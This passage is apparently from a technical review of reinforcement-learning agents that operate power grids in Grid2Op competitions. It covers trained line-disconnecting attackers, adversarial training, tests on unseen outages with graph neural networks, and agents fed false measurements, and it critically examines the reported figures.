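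RTE and the Paris region ran the larger contest, on a 118-substation grid adapted to a possible French generation mix for 2035 with 30% renewables. Its attacks were harder to withstand. According to Grid2Op, the opponent could disconnect three lines at once, one in each of three areas, so agents faced N-3 states as well as N-1. In return, an agent could act on one line and one substation in each area at every step and simulate up to an hour ahead.

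The opponent drew its targets from 22 of the 186 lines, and 20 of those also went out of service for planned maintenance, so agents again had a fixed list of vulnerable lines to learn. The timing was probably less predictable than in 2020. The simulator's Grid2Op code for this type of attacker draws the waiting time from a geometric distribution, so an attack is equally likely at every step, no matter how long ago the last one came.

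Accounts differ on who won. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a French optimisation company that entered, puts the company's agent first on the final leaderboard with 64.96 points, ahead of rivals with 64.11 and 60.82. Van der Sar and colleagues place Artelys second, behind an agent they call LJN-2024, but they treat the Delft and Paris contests as one. The agent that topped the leaderboard may not have won the prize.

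Both agents first learned to imitate a greedy search over a shortened list of actions, then trained by reinforcement learning, and both used an optimiser for redispatch. LJN-2024's list came from three searches: one for ordinary overloads, one for the aftermath of an attack, and one for actions that would lessen the effect of a future attack.

The total score combined three components. Artelys' figures fit a weighting of 60% for operating the grid, 15% for avoiding curtailment of renewables and 25% for alerts, in which an agent warned that it might not survive a line loss within the next hour. The runner-up scored slightly higher on operation, by 61.93 to 61.52, but Artelys led overall because of its alerts, where it scored 61.13 against 48.97. Accurate alerts are useful to a human operator even if the agent doesn't survive more outages.

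Completion counts show more clearly how hard the triple attacks were. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, a blog post about a later agent, reports results on 208 week-long scenarios from the contest's data. The agent's best version completed 150 of them (72%) and lasted a little under three days on average in the rest. A version that chose actions for each area independently completed only 135. Coordinating the areas evidently helped, since a change in one area also shifts power in the others.

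Only one part of the Paris contest measured the same agent under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In the "Sim2Real" track, entrants built their agents on a simple grid simulator, and the organisers ran them on a more realistic one that the entrants had never seen. Artelys' agent fell from 66.24 to 61.74 points, a loss of 7%. After retraining on a few scenarios from the new simulator, it scored 63.29, regaining about a third of the loss.

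The loss is small, but the figure comes from the entrant's own account of a single agent. The harder-grid problem also applies here, because the realistic simulator may have been more difficult for any operator. This score also left out alerts and gave curtailment a weight of about 20%, so the agent may have lost points for wasting more renewable energy as well as for more blackouts.

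## A trained attacker against the competition winners

The opponents in these contests chose their targets by fixed formulas. In 2021 Alexander Pan and four colleagues trained a neural network to choose targets, rewarding it for causing blackouts. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, they tested it against the winners of the 2020 robustness track and the earlier contest without attacks. Baidu's robustness-track agent kept the undisturbed grid running for three full days, but lasted 35 minutes on average under the trained attacker.

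Pan and colleagues concluded that learned grid operators are fragile, but two aspects of their study make it harder to tell how much of the collapse was due to the agents. Their attacks could come about six times as often as the competition's, and they do not report how long the grid would have lasted under attack with no agent.

### How the attacker learns

The attacker learns in the same way as an agent, with the goal reversed. Pan and colleagues froze the agent, so that it went on operating the grid but stopped learning, and let the attacker play against it over many runs. The attacker observes the grid, disconnects a line from a short list, and receives the agent's reward with the sign flipped. If J(θ, θ′) is the total reward that an agent with network weights θ can expect against an attacker with weights θ′, training looks for

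min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′), with θ fixed.

The agent earns a positive reward for every step the grid keeps running and nothing in a blackout, so the attacker does best by ending the run early.

In the main tests, the attacker trained against the agent it later attacked. In the transfer tests, it trained against a stand-in and then attacked a different agent. The transfer tests are closer to a real attack, because an intruder would probably not have a copy of the operator's software.

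A trained attacker may come closer than a fixed formula to the optimal opponent that Omnes and colleagues defined but did not build. The *Opponent Modeling* page of the Grid2Op simulator's documentation describes a similar "oracle" as very hard to find, and training is not guaranteed to find the worst line to attack. If the attacker causes a blackout, either the agent or the grid has a weakness, but if it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

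An attacker also needs limits, because cutting every line into a town ends the run no matter which operator is in control. Pan and colleagues let their attacker strike once every 50 steps and choose from about a sixth of the lines. They also excluded lines from its targets if losing them caused an immediate blackout. This ruled out the most obvious cases in which no operator could have helped, but kept any line whose loss leads to an unavoidable collapse several steps later.

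### Steps survived

Each run could last up to 864 steps, or three days. The figures below are average survival times, in steps, over ten test scenarios. The random attacker picks lines from its list with equal probability, while the weighted attacker favours heavily loaded lines, as the competition's opponent did.

| Attacker | Baidu's agent, 36 substations | KAIST's agent, 36 substations | KAIST's agent, 14 substations |
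|---|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 738 | 813 |
| Random | 104 | 55 | 343 |
| Weighted random | 155 | 44 | 322 |
| Trained | 7 | 35 | 160 |

KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, won the contest that had no attacks. Pan and colleagues warn against comparing the columns, because each comes from a different test environment.

Training the attacker cut the survival of Baidu's agent from 104 steps to 7. On the larger grid, KAIST's agent survived only 20 fewer steps against the trained attacker than against the random one, with standard errors of 6 and 8 steps, and hardly fewer than against the weighted one. Elsewhere in the study, the KAIST agent lasted 18 steps in one test against a trained attacker and 46 in another, so a gap of 20 steps is weak evidence that training helped.

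Pan and colleagues report that their trained attacker reduced the winners' performance by over 90%, but random attacks alone would have caused most of that drop. They account for 97% of the steps that KAIST's agent lost on the larger grid, 89% of those that Baidu's agent lost, and 72% of those that KAIST's agent lost on the smaller grid.

### What the attack interval explains

An interval of 50 steps allows about 17 attacks in three days, compared with three in the competition. Pan and colleagues do not state how long each attack lasted. If each lasted four hours, as in the competition, a persistent attacker could have kept a line out 96% of the time, compared with about 17% in the competition. The agent would have had almost no time to return the grid to normal between attacks.

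Baidu's results under the weighted attacker suggest that the interval between attacks mattered. In the competition, its agent faced an opponent of the same type, with seven attacks a week, and completed 16 of 24 weeks on one of the hidden test sets. With attacks every 50 steps, it lasted 155 steps on average, or three to four attacks. The list of target lines may also have been different, so the interval is not the only possible cause. Isolating its effect would require running the same attacker at several intervals, which the study did not do.

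The interval between attacks also affects survival time, regardless of the agent's skill. An agent that always fails at the second attack lasts about 50 steps after the first under one timetable and about 288 under the other. The number of attacks survived would be a fairer measure.

The blackout of Baidu's agent after 7 steps needs a different explanation. Pan and colleagues write that their attackers could not attack immediately and could attack every 50 steps. If the first attack also had to wait 50 steps, it could not have caused this blackout, and Baidu's agent never failed without an attack. The 50-step wait probably applied only between attacks, so the first could come within a few steps of the start. One attack would then have been enough, which fits their remark that the trained attacker usually needed only one.

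If so, frequent attacks explain much of the damage under the random attackers, but not the 35-minute collapse, because Baidu's agent failed at the first attack. An attack that early leaves hardly any time to prepare. Omnes and colleagues had found that this agent was unusually good at keeping the grid ready for a line loss, but a run that ends after 7 steps mostly tests its ability to repair the damage.

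### Attacks that carried over to other agents

For the transfer tests, Pan and colleagues added two weaker agents: one they call Nanyang, which had placed third in the earlier 2020 contest, and D3QN, a ready-made baseline. They trained an attacker against each of the three agents, then tested every attacker against every agent. The table shows how many steps each agent survived against each attacker.

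| Attacker trained against | KAIST's agent | Nanyang | D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST's agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

The attacker trained against KAIST's agent brought Nanyang's agent down in 98 steps, faster than the attacker trained against Nanyang's agent. Pan and colleagues infer that it had learned which lines were critical to the grid, not just how to exploit one agent's quirks. They add that an operator could not protect an agent simply by keeping its code secret.

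The inference is reasonable, but the table shows that the results also depend somewhat on the agent. KAIST's agent lasted 18 steps against its own attacker and 118 against Nanyang's. The D3QN column adds little evidence, because that agent scored −80.5 even without attacks, far worse than doing nothing, and would fail quickly against any attacker.

An attacker's success against agents it wasn't trained on also weakens the evidence that the agents are at fault. Another agent should cope with an attack that exploits one agent's quirks, but if the attack succeeds because it disconnects a line critical to the grid, the outage may be one that no agent could have handled.

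*ROAM* (2026) tests learned defenders that alter a grid to expose falsified measurements. A trained attacker exploited weaknesses specific to each defender's policy, so the transfer that Pan and colleagues found may not hold for other kinds of attack.

### The best agent in calm conditions was not the most robust

Without attacks, KAIST's agent scored 47.9 and Nanyang's scored 2.7. Under the attacker trained against KAIST's agent, Nanyang's did better, scoring −64.9 to KAIST's −81.7. That comparison puts KAIST's agent at a disadvantage, but Nanyang's agent still lasted ten times as long when each faced the attacker trained against it. KAIST's agent survived slightly longer only against the weak attacker trained on D3QN, and it still scored lower there.

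Pan and colleagues suggest that Nanyang withstood the attacks better because it combines two agents and takes its action from whichever predicts the higher reward. But without attacks, Nanyang's score of 2.7 was barely better than that of no agent at all, so doing nothing might have withstood the attacks equally well. Some of Nanyang's apparent robustness may be the resilience of a grid left alone, while a more active agent may have moved the grid into a layout that suits calm conditions but copes badly with the loss of a line.

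The study does not report a do-nothing run under the same attacks, which would help to settle this. Peter and Korkali (2024) included one in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used the 14-substation grid with 25% more load, disconnected one to five lines at the start, and then let a rule-based opponent attack at every step. Runs lasted at most 100 steps. With no agent, the grid lasted 70 steps on average after one initial outage, 37 after two and less than one after five.

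Their trained agent lasted between 95 and 99 steps however many lines were out, and did slightly better after five outages than after one. That is hard to believe of a grid with only 20 lines and an opponent that disconnects every heavily loaded line, so the agent's figures are weak evidence. The no-agent figures look more plausible, and they show how quickly a grid can become impossible to keep running without an agent. A reader would need to know the same about the grid that KAIST's and Baidu's agents were running.

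### Training against the attacker

Pan and colleagues then used the attacker to improve KAIST's agent. They trained the agent for 100 rounds without attacks and then 100 rounds under attack, because an untrained agent had struggled to learn under attack. They repeated the second stage with each type of attacker and tested each resulting agent against every attacker. The figures are again steps survived out of 864.

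| Agent trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Weighted random attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random attacker | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random attacker | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training an agent against the trained attacker raised its survival under that attacker from 46 steps (under four hours) to 333 (almost 28 hours). Training against random attacks gave no protection from the trained attacker, and the agent survived 24 steps. It didn't help much against random attacks either, under which the agent trained against the trained attacker lasted three times as long as the one trained against random attacks.

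Pan and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger attacker creates harder situations to learn from. But random attacks were already hard enough to end most runs early. The agent may also have learned more from the trained attacker because the attacks repeatedly targeted a few critical lines, which would give the agent far more practice with each line than evenly spread attacks would.

The same training improved performance on an undisturbed grid. The agent completed all ten scenarios, and its score rose from 41.2 to 56.3. Agents trained against random attackers had the same second stage but gained much less, so extra training time alone does not explain the improvement. The gain contrasts with van der Sar and colleagues' result on the 14-substation grid. Unlike their agent, KAIST's had learned to run an undisturbed grid before the attacks began, but whether that order explains the conflicting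 results is untested.

These results also provide part of the missing baseline. A retrained version of KAIST's agent lasted seven times as long on the same grid against the same attacker, so many of the early blackouts were probably avoidable. Because the attacker reacts to the state of the grid, the two versions may not have faced identical attacks throughout. In one example, though, both lost the line between substations 9 and 10 to the same attack. The original agent let another line overload, and the grid became unstable six steps later and soon blacked out. The retrained agent spread the power better and kept the grid running. There is no comparable evidence for Baidu's agent, because Pan and colleagues retrained only KAIST's.

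### Limits of the defence

The retrained agent still suffered blackouts. Its average score under the trained attacker was −39.0, below what doing nothing earns on an undisturbed grid.

It also faced an attacker that it knew. A full defence would solve

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′),

which means finding the agent that does best against whichever attacker is worst for it. Pan and colleagues instead fixed one attacker, θ₀′, and trained the agent to maximise J(θ, θ₀′). Whatever the agent, its reward against the worst attacker cannot be higher than its reward against this one. The improved score is therefore an upper limit on how well the agent would do against the worst attacker under the same rules.

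Nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained agent. Such an attacker could look for weaknesses that the retraining had left or created. The obvious remedy is to keep training the attacker and the agent in turn, but Pan and colleagues left this for later work, citing evidence from other fields that it converges slowly and does not make agents more robust.

The agent improved against the two random attackers, neither of which it had faced in training. It had therefore learned more than how to counter one opponent. But those attackers chose from the same restricted set of lines, so the results don't show how the agent would handle outages elsewhere on the grid. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* argues more broadly that defences learned from attacks stay tied to the attacks used in training.

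### Attackers in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the winners of the 2022 and 2023 contests, and fixed opponents are still common. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) disconnects random lines from a set list, pausing between attacks. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* uses the 36-substation grid with the competition's attack rate and counts a run as a success if the grid lasts 288 steps, which is long enough for about one attack.

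A controller entered in a 2026 contest benefited from a predictable opponent. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller, which has no learned component and was built for a 118-substation grid derived from the 2023 Paris contest. It completed 706 of 764 week-long runs, compared with 152 for doing nothing. Under the benchmark's rules, the opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line it can attack there is already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. Only 62 attacks took place across all 764 runs.

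When Krame Kadurha and colleagues stopped the controller from opening those lines, attacks rose to 2,378 and completed runs fell only to 679. Opening the lines was therefore not the main reason for its success. But even the restricted controller sometimes delayed reconnecting a line when reconnection would have let attacks resume. It faced about three attacks a week, while the opponent's nominal timetable allowed about 16.

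A baseline that followed the usual rule of reconnecting every line as soon as possible, and did nothing else, completed 92 runs, fewer than doing nothing at all. It suffered 3,513 attacks, because each reconnection could make a region open to attack again. Since an agent's behaviour can change how often the opponent attacks it, survival figures are hard to compare without the number of attacks. An attacker free to choose another line could exploit a controller that holds lines open, since this leaves the grid with less spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose testing against attackers that adapt their timing and targets, and training learned agents against several of them.

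Researchers have since trained an attacker and a defender together, though this defender sets generator output and sheds load rather than switching lines. Wei, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, test it with up to three components out. According to Wei (2025), in *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker sees the defender's planned settings before choosing what to disconnect. The defender does not see the attack in advance but receives the attacker's estimates of how much damage each option would do, which helps keep training stable. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, whereas KAIST's agent only had to learn to handle one unchanging attacker.

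## Line outages left out of training

The tests described so far compared agents trained on a fixed list of outages with agents trained on none. None of these tests involved training an agent on outages of some lines and then evaluating it on outages of others. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) reports the most direct test of that kind.

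Their networks learned by imitation, not by reinforcement. The researchers recorded the decisions of an expert program as it ran the grid, then trained the networks to copy them. The experiment therefore shows how well a trained network applies what it has learned to a new outage, but an agent trained by reinforcement might do better or worse.

### Six outages for training, two for the test

The grid had 14 substations and 20 lines. De Jong and colleagues split their scenarios into 28,000 single days, each starting from the standard layout. Both of their experts took no action while every line was below 97% of its limit. Above that, the greedy expert chose the action that gave the lowest maximum line loading in simulation. The N-1 expert chose the action with the least severe worst case over a set of single-line outages, a search similar to that of Lehna and colleagues' preventive program.

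The training data consisted of about 196,000 decisions, combining the N-1 expert's decisions on the full grid with the greedy expert's decisions on six versions of the grid, each with one line out all day. De Jong and colleagues held back two other outages, of lines 1 and 3, for the test. They also trained a set of networks, called the specialists below, on those two outages alone to estimate how well a network could do if its training had included those outages.

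The choice of lines matters because some outages on this grid may be impossible for any operator to handle. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, the same three researchers had run the greedy expert with each line out in turn. The expert completed nearly all days when a high-voltage line was out, and between 68% and 97% when a transformer or one particular low-voltage line was out. With most other low-voltage lines out, it failed almost every day. The researchers did not determine whether a better operator could have completed those days. De Jong and colleagues therefore tested the network only on outages that the expert could handle, so any failure was probably due to the network and not the outage itself.

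However, this also made the test easier. The greedy expert used much the same mix of actions for all the high-voltage outages, and a very different mix for the transformer outages. Lines 1 and 3 appear to belong to the high-voltage group, as do nearly all the training outages, so the networks faced new outages that called for mostly familiar actions. Leaving the transformer outages out of training would have made the test harder.

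### Plain networks and graph networks

De Jong and colleagues compared two types of network. One was a plain, or fully connected, network, which takes in all the grid's measurements as one list and has separate weights for each position. When a line is out, its measurements become zero. The measurements for lines 1 and 3 had hardly ever been zero in training, so the plain network had little chance to learn what a zero there meant.

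A graph network passes information along the grid's connections. Each generator, load and line end is a node with a list of numbers h describing it. In every layer, the network updates each node from its own numbers and those of its neighbours:

h′ᵤ = σ(W₁hᵤ + W₂ Σᵥ hᵥ + b).

The sum runs over the neighbours v of node u, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and b. Every node uses the same weights, so what the network learns from one missing line can apply to others. After eight such layers, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each node, indicating whether to move it to the other busbar of its substation.

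The usual graph connects objects that share a busbar but not objects on different busbars of the same substation, which is a flaw for this task because actions move objects between those busbars. De Jong and colleagues added the missing connections and gave them their own weights. The resulting graph network was more accurate than the one using the usual graph, on both familiar and unseen outages.

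They measured accuracy as the share of decisions in which a network chose exactly the expert's action:

| Network | Familiar grids | Unseen outages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Usual graph | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Improved graph | 78.5% | 65.1% |
| Specialist (improved graph) | – | 80.7% |

The plain network lost 42 points and the improved graph network lost 13. On the unseen outages, the graph design closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain network and the specialist. Closing the rest required training on the outages themselves.

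### Wrong actions and failed days

De Jong and colleagues then let the networks run the grid. Twice a day, an opponent disconnected one of the two unseen lines for four hours. The plain network, which had matched the expert in only about a third of its decisions, still completed 83.7% of the days. The improved graph network completed 88.0%, slightly more than the greedy expert's 86.3%.

One reason is that an action can differ from the expert's and still work. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, built their training method around this. They gave every action a weight, rather than recording only the expert's choice. The weight is proportional to exp((1 − ρₐ)/0.01), where ρₐ is the highest loading the action leaves. Three actions that leave loadings of 85%, 86% and 95% get weights of about 73%, 27% and almost nothing. An accuracy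 score would count the second action as wrong, though it is nearly as good as the first. On the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition, an agent trained this way did 17% better than the greedy expert that had supplied the data.

De Jong and colleagues add that a few difficult days produce many unusual states, so errors in those states lower accuracy a lot but affect only a few days. The two measures also cover different periods. The accuracy figures come only from states with an unseen line out, while in the operating test both lines were available for 16 hours out of 24 unless one tripped.

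Simulation checks caught many of the remaining errors. In the simplest version, the agent simulated the network's action and did nothing instead if the action would push a line further beyond its limit. Two stronger versions also switched to one of the experts whenever a line was overloaded. The table shows the percentage of days that each agent failed when the unseen lines went out:

| Support from simulation | Plain network | Improved graph network | Specialist |
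|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Check on each action | 12.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Check and greedy expert | 6.8 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Check and N-1 expert | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

Doing nothing failed on 45.8% of the days.

Without simulation, the improved graph network failed on 1.6 times as many days as the specialist, and with the strongest simulation support it failed on 3.1 times as many. The gap shrank from 4.7 to 3.1 points, but the specialist's failures fell by a larger proportion. Simulation therefore made an unfamiliar outage much less dangerous but did not make up for the lack of training on it. The choice of network also mattered less with simulation, since the graph network's lead over the plain one fell from 4.3 points to 0.9.

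The specialist's results also help estimate how many failures a better agent could have avoided. With the strongest support, the specialist failed on only 1.5% of days, so at most about 1.5% of days were impossible to save. The graph network failed on 12.0% of days, and most of those failures were therefore avoidable. With the strongest support it still failed on 4.6% of days, and about two thirds of those failures were avoidable. These figures are approximate because the runs had different random outages.

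The unseen outages were easier than the familiar ones. Doing nothing completed 54.2% of days when the opponent used the two unseen lines and 46.6% when it used the six training lines, and the greedy expert also did better with the unseen lines. Without simulation, the improved graph network completed 88.0% of days with the unseen lines and 87.8% with the training lines, but these similar rates could hide a loss from unfamiliarity because the unseen outages were easier. Agents can be compared fairly only when they faced the same outages.

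Even the comparison with the specialist is imperfect, because the specialist had trained only on grids missing line 1 or line 3 but spent most of each test day running a grid with both lines in place. A network trained on all the data might have done better than the specialist. If so, unfamiliarity with an outage hurts performance more than the table shows.

Two outages are also a small sample, and outages vary widely. In the earlier study, a plain network without simulation completed 97.7% of days with line 2 out and 88.2% with line 6 out, although it had trained on both. A different held-out pair could have given quite different results.

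### Larger grids and unfamiliar grids

A second experiment with unseen outages covers larger grids. Rajaei, Palensky and Cremer (2025), in *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting*, trained neural networks to predict which substations an operator should split to relieve an overloaded grid. An optimiser then works out the details. The networks are predictors rather than agents, and the researchers judged them on single moments, not on whether a grid survived.

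The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's recommendations that were right with the share of useful splits it found. A perfect score is 1. The graph network is the more elaborate of the two Rajaei and colleagues designed.

| Grid | Network | Trained and tested with no outages | Trained with none, tested with one | Trained and tested with one | Trained with one, tested with two |
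|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Plain | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 14 substations | Graph | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 118 substations | Plain | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 118 substations | Graph | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 300 substations | Plain | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 300 substations | Graph | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On the 14-substation grid, a graph network trained without outages was hardly better than a plain one when a line went out. It was clearly better only when trained on single outages and tested on two. This fits de Jong and colleagues' result, since their networks had trained on six outages before being tested on new ones. A graph network probably needs to train on some outages before its design helps with others.

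On the 300-substation grid with one line out, the graph network did as well as networks trained on single outages. Rajaei and colleagues explain that a larger grid is less affected by one outage and has more varied local layouts to learn from. This is encouraging for real networks, but the score is an average over randomly chosen outages. Most outages on a large grid barely change the flows, so the average could hide poor predictions for the few dangerous ones.

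Graph networks performed much worse when tested on a different grid from the one they were trained on, scoring between 0.28 and 0.39. Rajaei and colleagues then kept the central layers and used 10% of the new grid's data to retrain only the parts that take in the measurements and produce the prediction. This raised the scores to between 0.77 and 0.92. What the networks had learned about local power flows evidently helped on the new grid, but only after some retraining.

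### Agents published in 2026

Several agents from 2026 have high survival figures, but few of the tests behind them included unfamiliar outages.

In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained graph neural networks with reinforcement learning, which de Jong and colleagues had left for future work. They compared ten ways of representing the 14-substation grid as a graph, and also tested a plain neural network. The best representation, in which each node is a busbar, completed 96.7% of test runs. De Jong and colleagues' improved graph completed 93.3% and the plain network 92.9%, and the difference between these two is well within the variation between training runs.

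The small gap is consistent with the imitation results, in which graph networks had an advantage mainly on unseen outages, because this comparison left such outages out. According to Grid2Op, this environment has neither maintenance nor an opponent, and Degenkolb and colleagues describe no added outages.

One of their designs would be particularly interesting to test that way because it gives the network information about the effects of an outage before one happens. It connects every pair of lines and labels each connection with the share of one line's power that would move to the other if the first failed. For three identical lines in parallel, each share is one half. This design completed 94.8% of the runs on the undisturbed grid, but nobody has tested whether it helps when a line is lost.

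#### Tree search

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, built an agent in the style of AlphaZero, as enliteAI had for the 2022 competition. When a line passes 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 continuations, arranged as a tree of possible actions. At each branching point it explores the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

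Q is the average reward so far after action a in state s, P is the neural network's initial score for the action, and N counts earlier visits to the state or the action. The constant c sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. After the search, the agent takes the action whose branch kept the grid running longest.

The best version survived 98.4% of the 8,064 steps in a four-week run, compared with 91.8% for a strong agent without tree search and 10.5% for doing nothing. The 98.4% figure averages the best result from each of four training runs, so it somewhat overstates typical performance. The test scenarios were new but of the same kind as those in training. Zetto and colleagues mention no opponent or forced outages, so the only lines lost would have been those that tripped from overload.

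They also found that a list of 203 possible actions worked better than a list of 82 selected with single-line outages in mind. They suggest that the shorter list left out unusual layouts needed in extreme contingencies. This is plausible and would matter for unfamiliar outages, but a test without forced outages cannot confirm it. A search that never simulates a sudden line loss also does not specifically favor actions that prepare the grid for one.

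#### Physics-based priors

The agent in Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, did face attacks, on the largest of three grids. One graph network predicts the highest loading that each action would leave. The agent turns these predictions into a prior, a set of initial preferences between the actions:

p(a) ∝ exp(−ρ̂ₐ/τ),

where ρ̂ₐ is the predicted loading and a smaller τ favours the safest actions more strongly. This is the same formula as Hassouna and colleagues' weights, with predicted loadings in place of simulated ones. The agent keeps the actions with the lowest predicted loadings, up to 512 of them, and a second network, trained by reinforcement, chooses among them with the prior added to its own scores.

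| Grid | Outages in the test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Agent with the prior | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | None imposed | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 (greedy search) |
| 36 substations | Maintenance | 1,391 | 1,774 | Not clearly reported (greedy search) |
| 118 substations | Maintenance and attacks on up to three lines | 113 | 435 | 718 (specialised agent) |

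The figures are the average number of steps survived, out of 2,017, over five test weeks per grid. The specialised agent is a topology-only version of LJN-2024, from the 2023 Paris contest. On the 118-substation grid, the agent with the prior survived almost four times as long as ordinary reinforcement learning, but still only about a day and a half. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of its shortfall against LJN-2024 to its limit of one action at a time, when the rules allowed one in each of three areas.

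The attacks caused real outages, but these weren't new to the agent, because Dogoulis and Cordy held back weeks of data rather than lines, and the environment's opponent chooses its targets from a fixed list. They also don't report how long the grid survives when no action is taken, so it is unclear how much of the survival time was due to the agent.

This design could have particular trouble with outages left out of training. Although the prior draws on physics, its predictions come from a network trained on simulated examples, not from a power-flow calculation, so they may be wrong for those outages. A bad prediction can remove a good action before the second network evaluates it.

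#### A shielded agent on unseen grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) comes closest to testing reinforcement-learned agents on outages they were not trained on. Malik trained the agents in the standard 14-substation environment, which has no imposed outages, and then forced a line out in each test run. A learned policy proposed actions, and if a simulation check, called a "shield", predicted that an action would overload a line, the agent did nothing instead.

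Runs could last up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Over 20 runs, an ordinary agent survived 50 steps on average, an ordinary agent with a shield 158, and Malik's two-level agent with a shield all 200. The shield blocked the ordinary agent's proposals about 24 times per run and the two-level agent's once every four runs on average, so the difference between the two shielded agents came mainly from what they proposed.

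It is harder to tell how much skill those proposals required. The agents could only do nothing or disconnect one line, so an agent could fail by disconnecting lines too often and might do well just by leaving the grid alone. Malik did not test doing nothing. In Zetto and colleagues' study, a 14-substation grid left alone lasted 847 steps on average without forced outages, more than four times the length of Malik's runs. A forced outage would shorten that, but the ordinary agent may still have largely caused its own early failures. Malik also does not say which lines failed, so some of the outages may have been harmless.

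Malik then tested the agents, without retraining, on a larger grid from the 2021 competition. The ordinary agent, the shield alone, the two-level agent without a shield, and the two-level agent with a shield all survived the full 200 steps, so their survival times cannot be used to rank them. In one of Malik's descriptions, the shield-only variant chose its actions at random. If that version was the one tested, randomly proposed actions, filtered by the shield, were enough to reach the limit.

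The maximum loadings averaged 98% for the two-level agent without a shield, 91% for the shield alone, 88% for the ordinary agent and 87% for the full system. The full system was meant to improve on the ordinary agent but kept almost the same margin. On another, unnamed grid, the full system lasted 190 steps on average, but Malik gives no figures for other agents there.

It is uncertain whether any lines went out during these transfer tests. Grid2Op lists both maintenance and an opponent for the 2021 environment, but Malik does not mention either being active. Malik describes the grid as having 118 buses, while Grid2Op lists 36 substations and 59 lines. Malik also does not explain how a plain network built for a grid with 20 lines could run on one with 59. Rajaei and colleagues had to leave plain networks out of their transfer tests because the numbers of inputs and outputs differ between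 grids.

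## False and missing measurements

The agents in the tests so far could read the true loading of every line. In a real control room, those figures come from instruments and communication links, which can break down or be tampered with by an intruder. An agent acting on wrong figures can cause a blackout even when the grid is in a state the agent handled many times in training.

Suppose an agent has an activation threshold of 93% and a line is loaded to 102%. If the reading is 10% too low, the agent receives a value of 91.8% and does nothing until automatic protection, which measures the current separately, disconnects the line. If readings are 10% too high, a line at 85% appears to be at 93.5%, and the agent starts rearranging the grid unnecessarily.

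Good data are also hardest to get after a fault, when operators need them most. According to *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), operators may then have to work from instrument readings, customers' calls and fault indicators that are incomplete, late or contradictory.

### Changing only what the agent sees

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an agent on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid over 35 runs. They altered the agent's readings but not the grid, then compared the agent's performance with its performance on correct readings.

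This design keeps the equipment and demand the same, whereas attacks that disconnect lines can leave a grid that no operator could save. If the agent keeps the grid running with correct readings but not with false ones, the blackout was avoidable.

The false readings came from three sources. The first produced random faults like those of worn or broken instruments. The second altered readings by up to 10%, with changes calculated to mislead the agent. The third was a program trained to choose when to interfere.

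The agent's survival time and reward mostly stayed above 90% of normal under the random faults and the small calculated changes, but both fell below 30% under the trained disturber.

The difference may come from timing, the size of the changes, or both, because the disturber could replace a reading with zero or a very large value, while the calculated changes were capped at 10%. Researchers could separate the two effects by holding the trained disturber to the same cap or by letting a random program make the extreme changes.

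Extreme errors are easier to catch than small ones. The current flowing into a substation has to equal the current flowing out, so a false zero on a busy line usually contradicts the readings around it. Control rooms already run software that compares measurements in this way, and an agent that received its data through such software might avoid much of the damage from extreme errors.

A survival time below 30% of normal is also not far from the do-nothing agent's 21% on this grid in van der Sar and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different scenarios. The disturber may therefore have done little more than stop the agent from helping.

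### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Tjhay and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is how little the agent's behaviour and results change when its readings are wrong, from resilience, which is how it recovers from a fall in performance. They measure robustness by the reward lost, the share of actions that change and the survival time. They assess resilience by the depth and duration of the loss and how the agent recovers.

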